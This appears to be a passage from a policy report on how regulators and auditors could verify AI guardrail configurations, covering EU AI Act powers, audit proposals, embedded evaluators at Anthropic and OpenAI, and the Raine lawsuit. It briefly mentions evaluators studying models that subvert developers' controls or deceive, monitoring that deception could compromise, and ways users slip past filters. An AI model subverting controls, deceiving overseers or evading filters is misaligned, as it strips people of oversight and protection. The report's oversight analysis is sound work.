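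VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association that also sells advice on the subject, describes log entries in more detail. An entry includes the time, a component identifier, and what happened after an error, such as a retry, a fallback or an escalation to a person. An auditor could use such entries to find out whether the tool let CVs through when its cleaning program timed out. Most configuration files leave this out. But the summary doesn't mention component versions. According to VDE, the draft also sets no fixed format, so two companies could both follow it and produce logs that no single program can read.

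ISO/IEC acknowledges in the draft's introduction that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running. This is a fair reason not to fix every field in advance, but a weaker one for leaving out the configuration's hash, which takes almost no effort to record and which investigators will nearly always need.

### Monitoring after sale

Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data, including data from deployers, on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime, and to check whether the systems still comply. Providers must write a plan for this monitoring and include it in the technical documentation.

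The article doesn't mention guardrail versions either, but the analysis would be difficult without them. Suppose the share of shortlisted applicants who mention an illness falls by half in March. The provider can't tell whether the drop is due to chance, a change in the model or a missing guardrail unless it knows which settings were in use.

The Commission could ask for this information in its guidance on monitoring plans. The original Act called for a binding template, but the Omnibus replaced it with guidance, including a template, due by 2 September 2027. Providers will therefore be freer to leave out guardrail versions.

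Article 73 requires the provider to report and investigate a serious incident. During the investigation, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later search for the causes without first telling the authorities. Serious incidents include breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, and discrimination against sick applicants might well qualify. If it does, the engineer who wanted to switch the health rule back on quietly would have a legal reason to save the old configuration and tell someone. The restriction on altering the system does not protect that evidence if she corrected the setting before anyone noticed the harm.

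### What authorities can see

Article 21 of the AI Act requires a provider to give an authority, on a reasoned request, all the documentation needed to show that its system complies. The provider must also give access to the automatic logs, "to the extent such logs are under their control". If the hiring tool runs in the bank's cloud account, the provider may not control the logs.

The authority can then inspect the bank. The European Commission's *Article 74*, the current text with all amendments, applies EU product inspection law to AI systems and to everyone with duties under the Act, including deployers. That law already lets inspectors demand documents and data, inspect without notice, and obtain samples under a cover identity. Article 74 lets them do the last two remotely.

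The power to obtain samples under a cover identity could be especially useful for sending requests that the company can't recognise as tests. An authority could perhaps use it to submit invented CVs through ordinary accounts and see whether the tool ignores a mention of illness. The law was written with physical products in mind, so a company might dispute whether a series of requests to an online service counts as a sample.

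Article 74 gives authorities full access to a provider's documentation and to the data it used to train and test a high-risk system, where this is relevant and necessary to their work. They can see the source code only if it is necessary to assess compliance and if tests and checks based on the provider's data and documentation have been exhausted or have proved insufficient.

It isn't clear whether the rule for documentation or the rule for source code applies to a safety configuration. A file that lists filters and thresholds looks like documentation, and the provider could attach it to the Annex IV file, but a custom check written in Python, like the 100-word limit in Red Hat's example, looks like source code. An authority might get the main configuration file at once but have to exhaust its other methods before seeing the word limit. Companies that keep their rules in readable configuration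 files, outside the program code, will therefore be easier to inspect.

An investigation may also stall because the supplier of the underlying model won't share information. According to the European Commission's *Article 75*, a national authority that has made every appropriate effort to get the information can ask the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, to enforce access. The Office must give the authority whatever it considers relevant within 30 days.

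Authorities receive all of this information and must keep it confidential. The rejected applicant can't use these articles to demand the tool's logs or settings. The Act also creates a public database of high-risk systems, but its entries describe things like a system's purpose and basic logic, not its guardrail settings.

### A ban that can depend on safeguards

A new ban gives some providers outside the high-risk categories a strong reason to keep similar records. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms that the ban took effect on 2 December 2026. The ban covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of identifiable people without their explicit consent.

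No one may put a system on the market if producing such material is its intended purpose. For any other system, the European Union made the ban depend on two conditions, which must both hold:

1. The system's design makes such material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical modification.
2. The system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent that result reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

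A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of producing the material. A provider could therefore be legally allowed to offer one image generator but not another built on the same model, purely because their guardrails differ.

Recitals are introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret a law. Recital 12 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official publication of the Omnibus, lists guardrails on prompts, content filters, training a model to refuse, and detection of abuse as examples of safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material, taking into account foreseeable attempts to get around them.

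"Demonstrably" suggests that the provider should have evidence. But neither the ban nor recital 12 requires the provider to log anything or keep old configurations, and Article 12 applies only if the system is also high-risk. The need for records is an inference from what a provider would have to show in a dispute.

Suppose users of a photo-editing app report on 3 March that a certain wording gets past its filter, and the provider tightens the filter on 5 March. If an authority investigates in June, the provider will want to show which version was running on each date, when the report arrived, and how soon the new version reached every server. Dated configurations and release records would be good evidence of the correction, but the authority would need test results to judge whether either version was adequate.

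Testing carries legal risk because an auditor who defeats the filter may produce illegal material. Recital 13 recognises that evaluators may legitimately test systems for child sexual abuse material where national law gives them a defence. An auditor would need to check the relevant country's law before starting.

The penalties are the highest in the Act. Jarovsky gives the maximum as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) reports that national authorities are the main enforcers. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's Swedish news item *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). The final guidelines could clarify what evidence a provider should keep.

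### The AI Office's powers

The AI Office, rather than national authorities, supervises AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and AI systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. Exceptions include products under Annex I, critical infrastructure and certain systems from financial institutions.

| System | Who supervises its provider |
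|---|---|
| A model company's own chatbot | AI Office |
| Grok as part of X | AI Office |
| A hiring tool that a model company builds on its own model | AI Office |
| The bank's assistant, which one company built on another's model | National authority |
| A credit-scoring system that a bank builds on its own model | National financial supervisor |

The AI Office supervises a deployer only if it is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group of companies. If the bank bought its hiring tool from a model company, the Office would supervise that company and a national authority would supervise the bank. Evidence about one week in March could then be split between two companies and two regulators, though the Act requires the regulators to cooperate.

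Article 75a, which the Omnibus added, gives the AI Office all the powers of a national authority and several more. The Office can order a company to explain its AI system and give access to it. Its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. The Office can use these powers before opening a formal investigation.

The Office can also order a company to retain all data and documents the Office considers necessary to assess compliance. This power isn't limited to high-risk systems, so it could preserve evidence about an ordinary chatbot that Article 12's logging requirement doesn't cover. If Article 75a had existed in July 2025, when retired instructions reached Grok, the Office could have ordered xAI to keep every record of the text the model received.

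A retention order can preserve only what still exists. If a company deletes its logs after 90 days and the order arrives on day 100, the logs from the first ten days are gone. Nor can the order recover the final text of prompts that the company never recorded. The article refers to data and documents, and it doesn't explicitly allow the Office to make a company start recording something new, such as the hash of its configuration. The Office might still achieve this through Article 75b, which lets a company under investigation offer commitments that the Office can make binding.

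Companies that disobey face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, generally whichever is higher. The Office can add periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. It can also fine a company for supplying false or misleading information, so a bank would risk a fine if it handed over a file showing a threshold of 0.5 for a week when the threshold was 0.9. The Office must publish its decisions and any penalties, taking confidentiality into account.

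Finally, the Office may appoint independent outside experts and auditors to help it monitor compliance. This is the Act's most direct link between a regulator's powers and an external audit of a running system. But Article 75a gives the Office's own officials the rights to enter premises and copy records, and it doesn't list what an appointed auditor may see. An auditor's access to configurations and logs would depend on what the Office ordered the company to provide.

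## What access do AI auditors get, and what do audit proposals ask for?

An auditor whom the EU's AI Office appoints could use the Office's orders to get evidence. Most outside evaluators have only a contract and see what the company agrees to show them. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to show some evaluators much more than before. But those agreements concern the two companies' own models and would not help anyone find out which fraud filter a bank ran on a given day.

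### Beyond questions and answers

The simplest way to test an AI system is through black-box access, which means sending it messages and reading the replies. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors should also see the model's weights and internal activity, because attacks that use these can find failures that testers would miss if they only wrote prompts. They also asked for "outside-the-box" information about how the company trained, tested and deployed the system.

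A safety configuration would count as outside-the-box information and would make black-box tests easier to interpret. Suppose a tester asks the bank's assistant for help with a scam and gets a refusal. The model may have refused, or the fraud filter may have blocked the message before it reached the model. With the configuration, the tester can see which filters are on and ask the bank to repeat the test with the fraud filter off. If the model then helps with the scam, the bank's protection against that request depends entirely on the filter.

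Companies worry that giving auditors deep access could leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggested that auditors could work through restricted interfaces, on the company's premises, or under legal agreements. At the end of 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators still had only the access ordinary users have.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues ask for deployment settings, model tests and evidence about company processes. They worry that an audit could be right about one component but misjudge the company as a whole. Some of their examples could happen at the bank, such as someone relaxing a filter's threshold or swapping in a different classifier after the audit. They define four assurance levels and describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

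| Level | Typical length | Evidence about safeguards | Rough cost | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | An overview of the safeguards, and the ability to switch safety classifiers on and off | $300,000–600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice |
| 2, moderate | Months | The ability to remove and examine every safeguard, and checks that the audited model is the deployed one | $1 million or more | Problems in systems the auditor did not sample |
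| 3, high | Several years | Detailed logs and automated detection of drift | Several million dollars a year | Deception that also compromises the monitoring |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Deployment configurations, tamper-evident logs and hardware attestation | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways of cheating |

The proposal covers only frontier developers, but the bank example can illustrate its levels. A level 1 auditor would largely take the bank's word that the threshold was 0.5. A level 2 auditor might discover that it was 0.9 for a week by sampling logs or interviewing the engineer. Level 3 monitoring should raise an alert on the Tuesday she changed it, and level 4 is meant to work even if the bank tampers with the monitoring. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. They recommended level 1 for frontier AI in general and level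 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

They want each certificate to state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety configuration and how people access the system. If one of these changes materially, the certificate should be flagged or downgraded until someone has reviewed it. A safety configuration would be especially useful for this part of their plan, because software could detect a change to it by comparing the hash of the live configuration with the one on the certificate.

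Deciding which changes are material is harder. A hash changes whether an engineer corrects a spelling mistake in a comment or deletes the fraud filter. The certificate would need to list the settings that matter and how much each may change. Brundage and colleagues say there is no consensus on what should trigger a new review.

### Licensed verifiers

Other proposals would have governments license private organisations to do the checking. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose that a government set the outcomes it wants, license private regulators to achieve them, and require AI companies to buy the services of one. Companies could choose their regulator, and the government could withdraw the licence of any regulator that failed to achieve the outcomes.

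California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, proposed voluntary certification for AI developers. The state's attorney general would designate private bodies to certify them, and a certified developer would have a stronger defence in some lawsuits over injuries.

Both plans let the verifier choose much of the evidence. One verifier might read every configuration while another might only test models, and a company would have some reason to pick the verifier that asked for less. The government could counter this by requiring every verifier to collect the same minimum evidence. A safety configuration would be a sensible part of that minimum, because it takes little effort to supply and lets the government compare verifiers' work.

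| Proposal | Deployment settings | Model tests | Company processes | Would a safety configuration help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues | Yes, as outside-the-box information | Yes, including tests that use the model's internals | Yes, especially development and testing | Yes, for interpreting test results |
| Brundage and colleagues | Yes, in more detail at higher levels | Yes | Yes, including staff interviews | Yes, for tying a certificate to stated conditions |
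| Licensed verifiers | Up to the verifier | Up to the verifier | Up to the verifier | Yes, as part of a common minimum |

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from the nonprofit evaluator METR. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members, and Anthropic can't veto publication of its conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplied workspace and company equipment and can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

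OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors. The details come partly from the assessors' announcements and partly from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes the terms at length.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Released and unreleased models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and some researchers |
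| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | Versions of the model from that run, training and test records, and monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents |
| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing activity inside models | The models' internals |

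None of this work covers customers' deployments. OpenAI describes its initial focus as safeguards for models "during training and internal use", and METR's job at Anthropic is to assess the risks of Anthropic's own models. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. An auditor of the bank would need a separate agreement with the bank and the application company. The model supplier's evaluators might know how often the model misbehaves, but not whether the old phone app bypasses the filter.

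The agreements are still useful as models for an auditor's contract. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff will have six weeks on site from early December. OpenAI approves the staff, can refuse requests for more access and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce controls what its report concludes. It will publish a list of its requests and whether OpenAI agreed to them, and it can disclose whether redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. A more serious restriction is that Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but can't publish any results about it.

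Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain the limits of its work as essential.

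Critics note that the access is much narrower than an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to "employee-level" access. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

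Conversations with staff matter for configurations too. Someone at the bank might mention over lunch that an engineer had changed the threshold directly on the live servers. An auditor who could speak only to people the bank had chosen would be less likely to hear about it.

The restrictions may already be affecting results. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (4 December 2026) reports Apollo's claim that OpenAI narrowed the pilot. Nightingale's researchers think this could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

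Auditors can get deep access while the public still learns little. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A committee of the British House of Commons then asked for the missing material. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December, saying the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

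Redaction need not remove information that matters to a report's conclusions. METR's report from earlier in the year states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. An audit of a configuration might also lose little to redaction, since the auditor could publish the finding that the bank ran the declared version on 99.9% of requests without revealing any thresholds.

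Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) responds that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic announced its terms, but the objection about authority still seems right. A bank can't remove its supervisor after a bad report, but a company can withdraw access from an evaluator working under contract. The evaluator can report the withdrawal, which would embarrass the company, but can't force it to keep providing access.

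### Compulsory audits in New York and the EU

Laws can require audits, but companies may still avoid them. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, and divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool shortlists 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8, but the law doesn't set a minimum ratio that tools must meet.

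*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do, so an outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer is exempt or breaking the law.

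Official checks did not fill this gap. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city department in charge had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department had received only two complaints about such tools, perhaps because few rejected applicants know that software assessed them.

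Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024) and found that auditors struggled to get data from employers and from the companies that make the tools. People also disagreed about who counted as an independent auditor.

The New York audit measures outcomes and does not require disclosure of the tool's settings. It would not reveal the week when an engineer stopped the hiring tool from deleting health references, because illness isn't one of the audit's categories and a yearly average can hide one bad week. A dated configuration would at least let a regulator check whether the tool in use was still the one the auditor had tested.

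The EU's Digital Services Act gives auditors stronger rights. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year and give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises. The auditor's opinion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. A company that receives recommendations has a month to adopt a report explaining how it will carry them out or justifying not doing so. It can remove confidential information from the public version, but regulators receive everything.

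Compliance is easier to see under this law than under New York's, because the European Commission designates the companies by name. The first audit reports came out in late 2024, but they have not replaced investigations by the regulator. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million over its paid verification badges, its advertising database and researchers' access to data. It had published its preliminary findings in July 2024, several months before the audit reports appeared.

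A law requiring configuration audits should list the deployments it covers or have a regulator designate them. Otherwise, the companies with the weakest safeguards could decide that the law does not apply to them. The law should also give auditors a right to the data, since employers and banks are unlikely to volunteer evidence of their own mistakes.

### OpenAI's guidelines as evidence in court

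Outsiders have already used successive versions of a safety document as evidence in a lawsuit. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. They allege that the chatbot encouraged him and that OpenAI knowingly weakened its protections.

Their amended complaint of October 2025 compares OpenAI's guidelines for how its models should behave:

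| Version | What the parents allege about self-harm |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | The guidelines told ChatGPT to refuse to discuss it. |
| May 2024 | New guidelines told it not to "change or quit the conversation". |
| February 2025 | OpenAI moved the subject from its disallowed content to situations needing extra care. |

The dates matter to the parents' case because OpenAI launched GPT-4o, the model Adam used, days after the May 2024 version of its guidelines appeared. The later guidelines are public and dated, so the parents could quote the changes before OpenAI handed over any internal documents.

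OpenAI disputes the parents' account. When they amended the complaint, the company expressed sympathy for the family and pointed to safeguards such as crisis hotlines and the rerouting of sensitive conversations to safer models. In its formal answer of November 2025, it denied causing the death. It argued that Adam had broken its terms of use, including by bypassing protective measures, that he had been at risk long before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said the complaint quoted the chats selectively.

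The versions show what OpenAI wrote and when, but people can still disagree about what the wording meant. In the May 2024 guidelines, OpenAI also told the model to encourage people to seek support and to provide crisis resources. The parents see the instruction to stay in the conversation as the removal of a safeguard, but someone could reasonably see it as a way to avoid abandoning a person in distress.

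The guidelines do not show what the software did either. They describe how a model should behave, and OpenAI trains the model to follow them more closely, whereas a guardrail's software applies its configuration directly. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, yet nothing stopped the conversations. A configuration could help a court test that claim by showing what OpenAI had set its software to do at each level of confidence. The published guidelines do not contain those settings.

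### Should companies publish their settings?

Publication lets many people check a company's claims, including people the company would not have chosen as auditors. Users noticed the line about Elon Musk and Donald Trump in Grok's prompt because xAI had left the prompt readable. Publication also creates a record that the company can't easily revise after something goes wrong.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that researchers can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on evaluators' opaque judgment. She is writing about the risk that people lose control of AI, and she observes that companies rarely make structured claims that anyone could cleanly verify or disprove. A bank's configuration deals with much smaller risks, but it contains such claims. If banks published their configurations, researchers could compare them and ask why one bank required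 an employee's approval for a new address and another did not.

However, Anthropic says that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Both concerns apply to guardrails. For example, a bank may have spent years and a lot of money learning which combinations of events indicate fraud, and a competitor could quickly copy the resulting rules.

How much a file helps an attacker depends on what is in it. If it states that an employee reviews every payment of £1,000 or more to a new payee, a thief can avoid review by sending £999. A list of blocked phrases is nearly as useful. Knowing that the fraud filter's threshold is 0.5 helps much less, unless the thief also has a copy of the classifier and can try different wordings until one scores below 0.5.

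The bank could therefore publish part of its configuration, showing customers and researchers which guardrails exist, when each version took effect, how long it keeps logs and what happens if a filter fails. It could keep the exact amounts, phrases and combinations confidential but let an auditor check them. Some secrecy protects only the bank, so the auditor should also be able to challenge what the bank withholds.

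### Publishing a hash now and showing the file later

Even for the confidential parts, the bank can fix its claim in public without revealing it:

1. The bank adds a long random value to the file and computes a hash of the two together.
2. It sends the hash to an outside record that notes the date and that the bank can't edit.
3. Months later, it gives an auditor the file and the random value.
4. The auditor computes the hash again and compares it with the one in the record.

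The random value prevents guessing, as it does for hashed messages in a log. Without it, a competitor who knew everything in the file except a two-decimal threshold could hash all 101 possible values from 0.00 to 1.00 and see which one matched.

If the hashes match, the auditor knows that the bank had exactly this file by the recorded date and did not write it after the fraud came to light. The match is evidence that the bank declared this configuration, but it doesn't establish that the bank's servers ran it.

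A dishonest bank could also publish two hashes on the same day, one for a file with a threshold of 0.5 and one for a file with 0.9, and later show the auditor whichever file looked better. To prevent this, the record should keep one numbered sequence of versions for each deployment, with each new version replacing the last, and the auditor should receive every file in the sequence. The bank could still leave the looser file out of the record. But if the filter's log records the configuration's hash with each request, Wednesday's entries would contain a hash that the public record lacks. The hashes can be compared only if the log uses the same random value as the public record or the auditor recomputes them from the file.

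The public could also see from the sequence that the bank changed its configuration on a Tuesday and again on the Friday, and could ask why.

The bank could also hash each setting separately, with its own random value, and combine the hashes in a Merkle tree, as some logs do. It could then prove to a journalist that it keeps logs for 184 days without revealing the fraud threshold. The auditor would still need the whole file, because a bank choosing which settings to reveal would pick the flattering ones.

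The method fails if the bank later refuses to show the file or claims to have lost it, since nobody can recover a file from its hash. A contract or a law would have to require the bank to keep every version of the file and hand over any that auditors request. Brundage and colleagues suggest that when a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors already can.

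### Who would pay the auditors?

Philanthropists and AI companies pay for most outside assessments of frontier models. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. Taking no fee is better for Transluce's independence, but charities are unlikely to pay for an audit of every bank's chatbot.

The usual alternative is for the audited company to pay, as platforms do under the Digital Services Act and cloud companies do for a FedRAMP assessment. An auditor who wants to be hired again may then go easy on the client. To reduce this risk, Brundage and colleagues want fees that don't depend on the result, public disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and the companies they audited. They note that other fields often treat 10% or 15% of an audit firm's income as the point at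 which reliance on one client threatens its independence, but that AI auditors might find it hard to stay below this because there are so few frontier developers.

They also list other possible payers, including insurers, businesses that buy AI products, a fund run by a regulator, and an industry-wide levy. They don't recommend one, because there is little evidence about which works best. An insurer seems promising for the bank's assistant, provided insurers offer such cover, because the insurer would lose money if it accepted a false claim about the fraud filter. A levy would break the link between auditor and client most completely, but it would probably need a law.

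The cost also depends on how much work auditors can share. Even the cheapest audit in Brundage and colleagues' estimates would be too expensive to justify for a small bank's chatbot. But if an application company sold the same assistant to 200 banks, one $400,000 audit of the shared software would cost each bank $2,000. An auditor would then need to check only the settings each bank had chosen, and software could do much of this checking if the settings were in a common format.

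### Who would maintain a common format?

No organisation has clearly taken on this job for AI guardrails. The Cloud Security Alliance has a catalogue of controls, ISO and the European standards bodies are working on logging, and NIST has experience with OSCAL. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, publishes AEF-1, a standard for describing the conditions of an assessment, including limits on access and publication. Transluce will use it in its report. AEF-1 makes audits easier to compare, but it isn't a format for the audited company's settings.

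Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. It would set standards, subject to a government's approval, inspect auditors' work, and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. They want many of its board members to come from outside both AI and auditing, to keep the industry from controlling it. The body could also choose a format for configurations, or at least decide which facts every configuration must contain.

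Whoever developed a shared format for guardrails would have to settle many small questions about what the settings mean. A threshold of 0.5 might block a message that scores exactly 0.5 at one company but not at another, and Amazon's "MEDIUM" has no obvious equivalent on either company's scale. The maintainers would also need staff and steady funding to update the format as new kinds of guardrail appeared, and a way to get companies to use it. Cloud companies ignored OSCAL while it was optional under FedRAMP's older rules, and companies would probably ignore a guardrail format too unless large customers, insurers or regulators insisted on it.
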